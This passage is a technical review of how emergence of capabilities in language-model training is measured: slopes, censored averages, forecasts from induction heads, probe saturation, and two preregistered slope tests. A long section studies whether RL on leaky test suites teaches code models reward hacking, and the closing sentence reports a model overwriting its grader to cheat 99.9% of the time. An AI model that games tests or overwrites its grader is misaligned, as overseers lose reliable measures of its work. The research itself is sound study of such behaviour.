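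Baherwani and colleagues used the same kind of sentence in one of their tests, but the dip does not contradict their assumption, because they required the correct name to be the model's first choice among all tokens. At the low point, the model's first choice was neither name on 98.7% of Dahiya and Blondin's prompts, so by this rule there were almost no right answers to lose. The assumption fails when the test compares only the two names. If the model answers half the prompts correctly at the start and 31.7% at step 2,000, at least 18% of the prompts must have gone from right to wrong.

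A second task from the paper shows what a slope measures when accuracy falls and then recovers. The prompt states a fact about one entity, then a fact about another, then asks about the first. Accuracy was 56.7% at step 512, 8.3% at step 3,000 and 91.7% at the final step, 143,000. The slopes below use the scores at the start and end of each window.

| Window, in steps | Change in accuracy, in points | Slope, points per 1,000 steps |
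|---|---|---|
| 512 to 3,000 | −48.4 | −19.5 |
| 3,000 to 143,000 | +83.4 | +0.60 |
| 512 to 143,000 | +35.0 | +0.25 |

An evaluator who stopped at step 3,000 would see a steep decline and might conclude that the model was losing the ability permanently. The slope over the whole run is positive, but it hides the dip and captures less than half of the later gain. A level measure with a 50% threshold would also mislead, because it would count the capability as having emerged by step 512, when the model was doing little better than guessing. A two-choice test needs a threshold well above 50%, and preferably a requirement that the score stay above it for several checkpoints.

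A model that has learned nothing relevant to a two-choice test should score about 50%, so a score clearly below that is informative. Dong (2026, *The Kinetics of Training*) found below-chance scores before the rise in performance on every two-choice test in the study, and proposes them as an early warning of that rise. Dong acknowledges that the evidence is only a correlation. Some capabilities may also give no such warning. Dahiya and Blondin's 410-million-parameter model already scored 55.3% on a test of whether a completed date is later than a starting year, at the early checkpoint where the smaller and larger models scored below chance.

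### Averages that leave out the failures

Averaging only the successful runs makes a capability appear to emerge earlier than it does, as happened with the 25 grokking networks. This bias can also put two models in the wrong order.

Suppose ten seeds of a small model train for 143,000 steps. Six learn a task, at 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 and 120 thousand steps, and four never do. Of ten seeds of a larger model, six learn the task at the same steps as those six, and the other four learn it at 125, 130, 135 and 140 thousand steps, so the larger model is at least as good in every respect.

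| Summary, in thousands of steps | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the successful runs | 60 | 89 |
| Mean with failures entered as 144 | 93.6 | 89 |
| Median with failures counted as later than the end | 105 | 105 |
| Runs that succeeded | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The small model learns the task almost 30,000 steps sooner than the larger model when only successful runs are averaged. This average excludes the small model's failed runs but includes the larger model's late successes, which raise its average.

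Treating each failed run as if the capability emerged just after training ended, as Liu and colleagues did when ranking tasks, puts the two models in the right order. But the result depends on how long the researchers trained the models. If the small model's runs continued to 300 thousand steps and the same four still failed, entering them as 301 thousand would raise its mean from 93.6 thousand to 156.4 thousand.

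The median doesn't depend on how late the failures are, because with ten runs it is halfway between the fifth and sixth dates, here 90 and 120. However, it requires more than half the runs to succeed, and in this example it doesn't show the difference between the models at all. The median should therefore be reported with the success rate, which is imprecise with ten seeds. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

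Dong tested the median on small networks. In three settings where some runs had failed, Dong repeated the experiment with twice as much training. The original medians, which treated failed runs as if the capability would emerge after training ended, matched the new results exactly. Medians that included only the successful runs were 15% to 19% too low.

Excluding failed runs probably doesn't undermine Baherwani and colleagues' finding that larger models learn earlier. They define an emergence point only for runs that succeed, and the failures were among the smaller models. The averages therefore make the small models look faster than they are, so the true difference between small and large models should be greater than the measured one.

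Averaging scores instead of dates can hide the same split. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports experiments that applied reinforcement learning with random rewards to successive checkpoints of a language model. In eight runs from one checkpoint, accuracy on synthetic mathematics problems started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the runs gained at least 45 points, reaching between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have changed by between −6 and +4 points on average. A reader who saw only the mean would expect every run to improve moderately.

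### Flat curves with different futures

A slope measure would be most useful as a warning if it began to rise before a capability became visible. Dong found almost no such rise before induction appeared. The induction score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.000001 to 0.00001 per step. Even at the higher rate, the score would take 6,700 steps to gain 6.7 points out of 100, the smallest gain detectable in the earlier example with six checkpoints and an error of 2 points. Pythia models develop induction heads after only about 1,000 steps.

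Dong's explanation is that these capabilities need several parts to work together, and having only some of them gives the model almost no benefit. To test this, Dong disabled one necessary attention head at a time in Pythia models near the point of emergence, across seven capabilities. A median of 17% of the capability remained, whereas between 50% and 83% would have remained if each part contributed its share. Disabling a head that was not one of the parts had no effect.

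Runs whose curves are flat at first can also end very differently. Dong continued training 70-million-parameter Pythia models that did not yet have the induction mechanism, mixing passages of repeated tokens into ordinary text. None of the 12 runs in which these passages made up 26% of the mix or less developed induction, but four of the five runs at 28% did. A zero slope at 26% therefore does not indicate that a small change in the data would produce the capability.

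In another experiment, Dong first trained the models on ordinary text alone and added the repeated passages later. Without a delay, induction took about 500 further steps to appear, compared with about 1,100 after a delay of 600 or 1,200 steps. After a delay of 3,600 steps, it did not appear within 4,400 further steps. The loss on ordinary text improved throughout the delay and the induction score stayed flat, so neither measure showed that the models were losing the ability to learn induction. Models learned induction in all six runs in which the parameters that determine where the heads attend were reset, and in none of the six runs without a reset.

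### A forecast from an earlier component

Other parts of the model may change before the capability does. An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, and Dong used this previous-token head to forecast when induction would appear. The method has three steps:

1. Find when the previous-token head's attention score first reaches 0.5.
2. Multiply that training step by 1.241, a ratio fitted on five Pythia models.
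3. Take the result as the step at which the induction score will reach 0.5.

The forecast is the step at which the previous-token head reaches 0.5, multiplied by a fixed ratio of about 1.24, so a head that reached 0.5 at step 800 would give a forecast of step 993. Dong fixed the ratio before testing it on six other Pythia models. All six forecasts were within 25% of the observed step, with a median error of 5%. The ratio was 1.244 in OLMo-1B, which has a different architecture and training data. Forecasts from 200 randomly chosen heads had an error of 42.5%.

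This forecast uses a level measure, the first crossing of an absolute threshold, but applies it to a component instead of the capability. It does not use the slope of the capability's own score.

The warning is short, about a quarter of the training done so far. In the example it is 193 steps, while Pythia's public checkpoints from that period are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. The observed dates are therefore estimates interpolated between checkpoints, and other reasonable choices of threshold and interpolation gave median errors between 4.4% and 13.0%. Random heads are also a weak baseline. All Pythia models have the same batch size and context size, so the formula from the previous section gives them all the same emergence point, and guessing the average date of the five fitted models might also do well.

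A model that learns a precursor may still not learn the later skill. Dong tested whether models could infer which labels to use from a few examples in the prompt. This skill appeared at about step 12,400 in the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, step 3,900 in the one with 410 million and step 3,800 in the one with 1 billion, roughly five times as late as induction. The 70-million-parameter model developed induction but did not acquire the later skill in 143,000 steps. Dong made advance forecasts only for induction, but a forecast that multiplied the induction step by five would have wrongly predicted that this model would acquire the later skill.

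### Signals that mostly separate easy tasks from hard ones

In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) tested a more general kind of early signal, which does not require knowing the parts of a capability. Billa trained small transformers of five sizes, up to 85 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication, and counted a task as emerged once accuracy stayed above 10% for five checkpoints in a row.

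The signal was RankMe, a measure of how many dimensions a model's internal activations effectively use on a task. To calculate it, take the singular values of the activations, which give the strength of each independent direction, and divide each by their total. If the resulting fractions are pᵢ, then

RankMe = e^(−sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two equally strong directions give a RankMe of 2. If one direction has 90% of the strength and the other 10%, RankMe is 1.38.

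RankMe fell sharply on every task during the first 200 steps. Its lowest value predicted the order in which tasks would emerge, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 depending on model size. The difference between easy and hard tasks could account for much of this correlation. Four easy tasks emerged within about 1,000 steps, and four hard ones took thousands or tens of thousands. A signal that put every easy task before every hard one, but ordered the tasks within each group at random, would have an expected correlation of 0.76.

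Billa therefore checked how often RankMe put pairs of tasks in the right order, where guessing would give 50%.

| Pairs of tasks | Order predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| One easy, one hard | 88% |
| Both hard | 78% |
| Both easy | 27% |
| Pairs whose order reverses between model sizes | 26% |

The first result is of little practical use because multiplication is obviously harder than copying. The result for hard tasks looks better, but Billa attributes most of it to the easiest and hardest of the four. The result for easy tasks is hard to interpret because there was sometimes no order to predict. At medium difficulty, for example, all four emerged at step 200 in the largest model. RankMe failed on pairs that reverse, which are the most demanding test because a fixed ranking of difficulty cannot predict a reversal.

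RankMe usually changed before accuracy on the hard tasks, in 75% to 100% of cases depending on model size. This pattern did not hold in Pythia, where RankMe changed after the behaviour in the 160-million-parameter model and the results were mixed at 410 million. Billa attributes the difference to Pythia learning from general text, without the separate tasks the small models trained on.

### Can anyone predict the date?

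*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* describes the exact moment when a capability emerges in a single run as unpredictable. Dong calls the induction forecasts a direct counterexample. The claims conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different capabilities and different sources of variation. Dong forecast induction, and the simplest repetition task in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments also emerged early, even in small models. Their evidence that emergence times are scattered comes mainly from copying longer strings. Dong's six test models also differed in size or in how their developers had filtered the training data. None was the same model retrained with a new seed, which is the variation Baherwani and colleagues studied.

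Dong's theory implies considerable randomness between seeds. In small networks learning an artificial task, with 60 seeds per setting, waiting times in the hardest settings were close to memoryless, meaning that a network that had trained for a long time without succeeding was about as likely to succeed in the next step as one that had just begun. If waiting times are exactly memoryless, one run in ten succeeds in less than 11% of the average time and one in ten takes more than 2.3 times the average, so a researcher who knew the average precisely still could not predict when a single run would succeed.

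A precursor would help predict when a capability emerges in a particular run only if it appeared earlier in the runs where the capability appears earlier. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests that the previous-token head may not vary enough for this. The study measured when these heads began to form in Pythia models with different seeds, how steeply their attention rose and how high it got. The timing was extremely consistent across seeds, although the smallest models started later and rose less steeply. If the previous-token head appears at nearly the same step in every seed, any forecast based on it will also be nearly the same for every seed. Its appearance could still predict induction well, but it wouldn't explain why one model learns to copy a string early and another never does.

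Researchers could test this with existing checkpoints by fixing a forecasting rule in advance and applying it to all ten Pythia seeds at each size, including the models that never learn the task. The rule would have to identify those models and predict when the others learn the task more accurately than guessing the average time for that size.

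## When a measure reaches its ceiling early in training

The flat curves in the previous section were near the floor, before a capability had appeared. A curve can also be flat near the ceiling, because the score rose early and had little room left to rise. This happens with many public benchmarks, and with any behaviour present from the first training step. The window slope is then close to zero whatever the model learns later. Some researchers switch to a second measure that is still changing. This can show what is changing inside the model, but it can also lead to a misleading emergence date.

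### What a probe measures

Probing is a good example of the problem. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activity. They give the model sentences with known labels, such as "moral" and "neutral", and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h. The probe then calculates

score = w · h + b

and answers "moral" if the score is positive. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe's accuracy on new sentences shows how well a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property.

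High probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) looked at six-option questions that Pythia-1.4B got wrong. In some cases, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model gave it a probability below one in six. The number of such cases grew from 64 to 147 over pretraining. A probe therefore shows when information becomes decodable inside the model, and the matching behaviour may come later, as in He and colleagues' grammar example.

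### Four properties at 37 checkpoints

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson probed all 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B at the 37 early checkpoints mentioned before, one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000 (about 76 billion tokens). The probes had to tell apart pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two:

- moral vocabulary: "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman"
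- sentiment: "excellent food" and "terrible food"
- compositional moral content, which depends on how the words combine: lying to one's parents to protect a younger brother, or to humiliate him
- syntax: a grammatical sentence and one with an error such as scrambled word order.

The onset of a property was the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over the layers, reached an absolute threshold of 0.70. The "words alone" column gives the accuracy of a classifier whose only input is which words a sentence contains.

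| Property | Words alone | Onset, in steps | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral vocabulary | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Compositional moral content | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

The properties emerged in the same order as in the "words alone" column, so the onset dates may mostly reflect how well the words alone predict each property. The order of the last two is also uncertain. The compositional curve averages four random splits of the data, which had separate onsets at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000, while the syntax curve comes from one split. With a threshold of 0.80, neither property would have counted as emerging.

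Reblitz-Richardson therefore ran a harder test for compositional content. The 200 sentence pairs belong to four types, and the probe was trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting words. Accuracy on this transfer test was 0.55 at step 0, close to guessing. It rose to 0.67 by step 2,000, 0.78 by step 5,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000, then stayed level through step 36,000, when it was 0.83. In the finished model, a classifier using words alone scored only 0.60 on the same test. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) recommends transfer tests of this kind because ordinary probe accuracy is compatible with very different internal representations.

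The level of the score indicates that the model had acquired this information by step 9,000. The score gained only about one point in the 27,000 steps that followed, so its slope was close to zero.

### How to compute fragility

Ordinary accuracy on moral vocabulary levelled off even sooner, at step 4,000. To see whether anything was still changing, the paper introduced a second measure, fragility, which is based on how much noise a probe can tolerate. The calculation for one checkpoint is as follows:

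1. Train a probe at each layer on the unaltered activations.
2. Add random noise to every number in the test activations. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
3. Test the same probe, without retraining it, with σ set to 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10.
4. Record the smallest σ at which accuracy falls below 0.6. This is the layer's critical noise. If accuracy never falls that far, record 10.
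5. Average the critical noise over the 16 layers.

A layer with low critical noise is fragile. Suppose a layer's accuracy is 0.94 at σ = 0.3, 0.88 at σ = 1 and 0.57 at σ = 3. Its critical noise is 3, although its accuracy fell below 0.6 somewhere between σ = 1 and σ = 3.

The table shows the results for moral vocabulary. The accuracies differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate set of probes.

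| Step | Mean accuracy | Mean critical noise | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 0.77 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.728 | 7.81 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.941 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.943 | 7.90 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.950 | 7.40 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.954 | 6.12 | 1.8 | 10.0 |

Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, accuracy rose by 1.3 points while mean critical noise fell by almost 40%, with much of the fall in the early layers. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that the model's encoding was still changing and that the early layers were becoming more brittle.

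The new measure, critical noise, also has a ceiling. A recorded value of 10 can mean that accuracy collapsed at σ = 10 or that it never collapsed, and the late layers stayed at 10 from step 1,000 onwards. The final average of 6.12 matches eight layers at 10, five at 3 and three at 1, so half the layers were still at the maximum. The early rise in critical noise also adds little to what accuracy had already shown. At step 0, average accuracy was below the 0.6 cutoff even without noise, so critical noise had to start low.

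### Three explanations for a flat line near the top

A score that stays near its maximum has at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different check.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model has stopped learning the property | The score matches the best that is theoretically possible, or harder tests of the same property are flat too |
| The test is too easy to show further learning | Scores still rise on harder questions, or on some categories within the test |
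| The score is stable but the internal encoding is changing | A probe from an early checkpoint fails on a later one, while a newly trained probe succeeds |

Statisticians have names for the first two cases. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, reserve "ceiling effect" for a true score that lies above the highest score the test can give. They use "performance asymptote" when people have reached the best performance they are capable of, so the observed score is the true one. They recommend Tobit models for ceiling effects. These models treat a top score as "at least this high", much like a right-censored date. The correction depends on assuming a distribution for the true scores, and the data provide little information for it if nearly every score is at the cap. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and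 ceiling effects* advises choosing an instrument without a ceiling.

Sometimes researchers can calculate the best possible score. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed 169 elements of the Python language through the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained largely on code. For 16 of them, the grammar constrains certain later tokens, and Wilam measured the loss at those positions. Most of these losses were flat after 84 billion tokens, 4% of the run. After the words "for x", more than one continuation is allowed, and predicting from only how often each one occurs gives an average loss of 0.571 nats. The model's loss was between 0.55 and 0.59, so it had reached the best possible score on this test.

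A measure can also level off before it reaches the best possible score. On code that reused a variable introduced by a "for" loop, the loss fell from 5.6 nats to 2.5 and then levelled off, well above what Wilam thinks is achievable. Some losses that had levelled off fell again when the developers lowered the learning rate near the end of training, and 7 of 23 finished clearly below their earlier plateau. The training data changed at the same time, so the learning rate may not be the cause, but either way the model had not reached its limit on those tests.

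Splitting an average score by category can show that most of a test, but not all of it, is too easy. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, probed five runs of BERT, an older language model, over 2 million steps. Scores for identifying parts of speech came within 10% of their final value in the first 10,000 steps, but the score for nouns kept improving. In a test of recognising names, dates and numbers, scores for most categories stagnated after that point, while those for people and organisations kept rising. The late gains were in categories where new examples keep appearing during training.

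The same researchers also replaced accuracy with codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit all the correct labels with the help of a probe, including the bits needed to describe the probe. If two probes are equally accurate, the simpler one has the shorter codelength. Codelength for parts of speech kept falling after the score had converged, which means the information was becoming easier to extract. Codelength is a closer substitute for accuracy than noise tolerance is, because it still measures how well a probe can recover the labels.

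Researchers can check whether an encoding has moved by testing an old probe on a new checkpoint. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this for information about a text's authorship, comparing models before and after post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). The encoding had hardly moved, since using a probe from the other checkpoint never reduced the separation between the classes by more than 0.15 standard deviations, averaged across models.

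In other cases the mechanism clearly changes while the score stays stable. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. In between, control of the behaviour passed from two attention heads to a different one, and the set of neurons responsible shrank to a few dozen. Wilam found that the neurons responding most strongly to each Python element in OpenCoder kept changing. He took the top 5% for each element and drew the test prompts twice to estimate noise, which made two such sets differ by 16%. Late in training, about 30% of a set changed beyond this noise over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. None of the 169 sets settled. To test his method, Wilam inserted artificial settling into the data. The method detected at least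 99% of the abrupt cases but missed gradual settling after about 500 billion tokens.

The plateaus at 0.77 in the OLMo-2 study are far below the maximum score, so they need a separate explanation. Either the model represents compositional content and syntax imperfectly, or the probe cannot extract them. Reblitz-Richardson proposes repeating the test on larger models, but changing the probe would be a more direct check. Each probe received a sentence's activations averaged over all its tokens, which discards much of the information about word order. A probe that kept the tokens separate might do better on the same checkpoints.

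### Whether the replacement tracks the same capability

A second measure can keep changing for reasons unrelated to the capability. Critical noise, for instance, depends on the size of the activations. If a sentence's activations lie at distance d from the probe's dividing line, noise with standard deviation σ leaves them on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 0.6 when σ is about 4d. If every activation in a layer shrank by half, d and the critical noise would halve too, although the two classes would be as separable as before.

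The revised version of *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, which tests stronger noise, reports that mean critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 after accuracy had flattened. When the noise was scaled to the typical size of each layer's activations, critical noise instead rose slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0. The apparent growth in brittleness was therefore mainly a change in the scale of the activations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found the same problem in a comparison between probes. More complex moral distinctions seemed more fragile, with critical noise of 5.02, 3.81 and 3.55, but this gradient also disappeared after rescaling.

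Rescaling does not remove every difference. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint on three kinds of text: fables and fairy tales, repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and Darwin's prose. Probe accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 for all three, but critical noise was 7.38 for the fables and fairy tales, 5.63 for the moral statements and 6.94 for Darwin, and the moral statements still stood out after rescaling. In the original units, the gap between the moral statements and Darwin is the same as if critical noise had dropped from 10 to 3 in three of the 16 layers. With one run per text, the difference is suggestive, but it is easy to read too much into it.

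The choice of unit can reverse a slope. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measured how strongly OpenCoder's neurons responded to each of 169 Python elements. In raw units, the response shrank over training for 148 elements. Relative to each neuron's ordinary variation, it grew for 144, because that variation was also shrinking. Probe accuracy stayed at about 0.998 or higher throughout, but the probe's margin, a continuous measure of how far apart it places the two classes, rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8. The margin's slope therefore depends on which half of the run a researcher looks at.

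Checkpoint spacing can also create false dates. In the drift study, Wilam at first found twelve sets of neurons that seemed to settle at about 1.5 trillion tokens, but only because the last checkpoints were closer together and less change had accumulated between them. The twelve dates disappeared when he corrected the rule for deciding when a set had settled.

Even a sound measurement of late change may not show when the capability emerged. Wilam removed the most responsive neurons and compared the damage with the effect of removing a random set of the same size. The extra loss was 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at 2 trillion. The model came to depend more on those neurons long after its predictions had stopped improving. The steepest step in this curve would therefore show when that dependence grew fastest, by which time the model could already predict the tokens.

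Replacing a saturated test with a harder one avoids some of these problems, since both tests measure performance. But the harder test measures when a more demanding skill emerges. If a model passes 80% on single-digit addition at step 2,000 and on five-digit addition at step 30,000, the later step is not a better estimate of when single-digit addition emerged.

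## Two preregistered tests that relied on slopes

A researcher who has already seen a learning curve can choose a window, score and cutoff that make a capability seem to have emerged or not. Preregistration guards against this by fixing the hypotheses, measures and decision rules before the data exist. Two studies from 2026 preregistered rules based on slopes. One examined whether small code models learn to exploit faulty tests, and the other examined when information inside a model becomes usable for steering its output. Neither rule detected a rise, but the first study reported that growth was "refuted" and the second that the result was "indeterminate". The verdicts differ largely because the two rules treat a slope near zero differently.

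### Rewarding code with tests that accept mistakes

Developers often train code models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward if its program passes a set of tests. These tests sometimes accept a wrong program, and they accept it every time, so the errors don't average out as random ones would. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) asked whether training teaches a model to exploit such tests. If it does, the share of rewarded programs that are wrong should grow during training. If training only rewards mistakes the model was already making, that share should stay constant from the start.

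The exercises came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained each model in two arms. The leaky arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, while the hardened arm used only the extra tests. The arms were otherwise identical, with 250 training tasks, 400 training steps and five random seeds. Zhang repeated the experiment in three model families, using Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion).

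The training method, GRPO, has the model write eight programs for a task and then makes the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The published totals imply about 6,400 programs per run, or 800 groups of eight, so each task came up only about three times in 400 steps. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn a trick that works on only one task.

Zhang counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Not all of these programs were wrong, because the extra tests also have faults. In one exercise, which asks for the longest run of capital letters, 48 of the 102 extra tests require answers that a correct program would not give. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the Qwen runs found that 48% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The figures for DeepSeek and Llama were 45% and 63%.

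The leaky arm earned 8.4 percentage points more reward in training than the hardened arm, but this had little visible effect on ability. On 292 tasks that the Qwen models had not trained on, the hardened arm finished 0.20 points ahead. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had fixed in advance.

### The level at the start of training

False positives were common from the first training steps. In the Qwen runs, they made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. They also came from much the same tasks throughout. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from each model and calculated the fraction of passing programs that were false positives. The rank correlation between this fraction and a task's false positives during training was 0.77 early in the run and 0.76 late.

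A share that is high from the first steps could still have been learned very quickly. To check, Zhang tested the models from before reinforcement learning on 11 tasks that had kept producing false positives. Each task had a characteristic faulty output. On 9 of the 11, that output was at least as common among the original model's false positives as among the trained model's. The count is 7 if the programs from all three families are pooled, and 10 if very small samples are excluded. In one of the two exceptions, the characteristic output rose from 50% of the original model's false positives to 94.5% of the trained model's.

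This comparison was exploratory. It is also weaker evidence about wrong code than the count suggests, because on four of the nine tasks the audit attributed the failures mainly to problems with the extra tests or to programs that were correct but slow. The other five tasks still support the view that the models made these mistakes before earning any reward for them.

### The slope over 800 steps

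Perhaps 400 steps were too few for exploitation to develop, so Zhang preregistered a second experiment with new 800-step runs of the DeepSeek and Llama models and three seeds per arm. The main measure was the share of groups with at least one rewarded program in which every rewarded program was a false positive. Training reinforces only false positives in these groups, whereas in a mixed group correct programs and false positives earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either. In the 400-step runs, between 12% and 14% of groups were of this kind.

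Growth required three things:

1. The slope of this share had to be positive, with an interval that excluded zero.
2. The share had to be higher in the second half of training than in the first.
3. At least one secondary measure had to agree.

None of the three conditions held in either family. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets, and slopes are in percentage points per 100 steps.

| Quantity | DeepSeek | Llama |
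|---|---|---|
| Slope of the main measure | −0.009 (−0.33 to +0.31) | −0.008 (−0.77 to +0.75) |
| Second half minus first half, in points | −0.20 (−1.77 to +1.38) | −0.37 (−1.22 to +0.48) |
| Slope of false positives as a share of rewarded programs | −0.12 (−0.53 to +0.28) | −0.15 (−0.53 to +0.23) |
| Slope of correct programs as a share of all programs | +0.75 (+0.41 to +1.09) | +1.26 (+0.84 to +1.68) |
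| Minimum detectable slope of the main measure | 0.43 | 1.0 |

The rising share of correct programs shows that the models were still learning. The flat slopes therefore don't mean that training had stalled.

### Refutation and failure to detect

The two slopes of the main measure are almost identical, but DeepSeek's is stronger evidence against growth. Its minimum detectable slope of 0.43 amounts to a rise of 3.4 points over 800 steps, so the experiment would probably have detected growth in the share from about 14% to 17.4%. For Llama, the corresponding rise is 8 points, from about 14% to 22%. Zhang calculated that the Llama runs would have missed a rise of four points about 63% of the time.

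The preregistration allowed the word "refuted" if the growth rule was not met. Based on the power calculation, Zhang used it only for the DeepSeek result and called the Llama result an underpowered failure to detect growth. The DeepSeek interval reaches +0.31, so a rise of up to 2.5 points over the run is compatible with the data, and the result refutes only faster growth than that. The minimum detectable slope also applies to only the first of the rule's three conditions. Because all three had to hold, the full rule would have detected growth at that slope less than 80% of the time.

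The contrast between the two families is also less certain than it looks. With a one-sided test and three seeds, the minimum detectable slope is about four standard errors, instead of the 2.8 in the earlier example, and each family's standard error is estimated from only three slopes. The DeepSeek slopes had a standard deviation of 0.19 and the Llama slopes 0.45. If both families were equally noisy, chance would produce a difference at least this large about three times in ten. A few more seeds could therefore have changed which result counted as a refutation.

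Researchers easily lose distinctions like this when they cite other people's results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports only that the false positives did not grow over 800 steps.

### Shares and rates

The share of rewarded programs that are wrong can fall even if the model writes wrong programs that get rewarded as often as before. Suppose 8 of 100 programs are wrong but rewarded, and 32 are correct. The wrong ones make up 20% of the rewarded programs. If the model later writes 42 correct programs out of 100 and still writes 8 that are wrong but rewarded, that share drops to 16%, while the rate over all programs stays at 8%.

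In symbols, let w be the fraction of all programs that are wrong but rewarded, and p the fraction that are rewarded. The share is s = w/p, and for small changes

change in s ≈ (change in w)/p − s × (change in p)/p

The second term is dilution. It lowers the share whenever more programs pass, whatever happens to the wrong ones.

Dilution explains a decline that Zhang found in the 800-step Llama runs. The share of rewarded programs that were genuinely wrong fell, with a slope of −0.25 points per 100 steps (interval −0.49 to −0.01). Most of the decline came early in the run, where the slope was −1.33. During the same period, the fraction of programs passing the original tests rose by 5.49 points per 100 steps. Dilution alone would have produced a slope of −1.48, enough to account for the whole early decline, so the decline doesn't show that training was gradually removing the mistakes.

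The rate of genuinely wrong programs showed no clear decline later in the run (slope −0.16, interval −0.61 to +0.28). Zhang therefore dropped the idea that training was removing these programs, under a clause in the preregistration. But by the standard applied to the Llama growth result, this is also a failure to detect a trend. The interval includes −0.43, the earlier estimate that the new runs were meant to check.

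A rate can also rise while the share stays flat. In the same Llama runs, false positives as a fraction of all programs rose by 0.155 points per 100 steps, or about 1.2 points over the run. One estimation method gave an interval above zero (+0.061 to +0.250), and another gave one that just included zero (−0.006 to +0.317). Most of the rise came early, when the model was passing more tests in general. The rate is better for measuring how many wrong programs get past the tests, and the share for measuring whether training favours them over correct ones.

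The 2,821 false positives in the Qwen runs were 8.8% of all programs and about 15% of rewarded ones, but Zhang at one point describes the 8.8% as a share of rewarded programs.

Pooling tasks creates a further problem, because training changes how much each task contributes to the total. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for each of two tasks:

| | Easy task | Hard task | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
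| Before: rewarded programs | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Before: wrong among them | 4 (5%) | 5 (50%) | 9 (10%) |
| After: rewarded programs | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| After: wrong among them | 4 (5%) | 30 (50%) | 34 (24%) |

The pooled share more than doubles even though the share on each task hasn't changed. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) calculated that this effect alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 points in their experiments on a small model learning single-digit multiplication. They recommend measuring the share within each task and then averaging.

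The same effect could hide growth in a pooled share that looks flat. Zhang checked for this in the 400-step runs by comparing each task only with itself. The slopes for genuinely wrong programs were then between −0.54 and +0.04 points per 100 steps, and no interval extended above +0.25. This check was not preregistered, but it makes it unlikely that pooling hid substantial growth.

### What the slope alone would have missed

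The slopes would have been zero even if the tests had never rewarded a wrong program, so they could not show that about 15% of the rewarded Qwen programs were false positives, or that roughly half of those were genuinely wrong. They also could not show whether the models had these faults before training or acquired them in the first few steps. That information came from the level at the start and the comparison with the original models. The slopes were still needed to show whether exploitation was growing.

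Zhang leaves open whether exploitation grows in larger models, in longer training or on longer tasks. The 800-step runs reused the same 250 exercises, so they tested new seeds but not new tasks. Zhang predicts that any growth would raise either the main measure or the frequency of rewarded false positives. A future test would have to choose one of these in advance, because in the Llama runs the main measure was flat while the frequency of rewarded false positives may have risen.

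Other studies have found growth where the model could discover a trick that works widely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model could overwrite the program that graded it, and its rate of cheating reached 99.9%.

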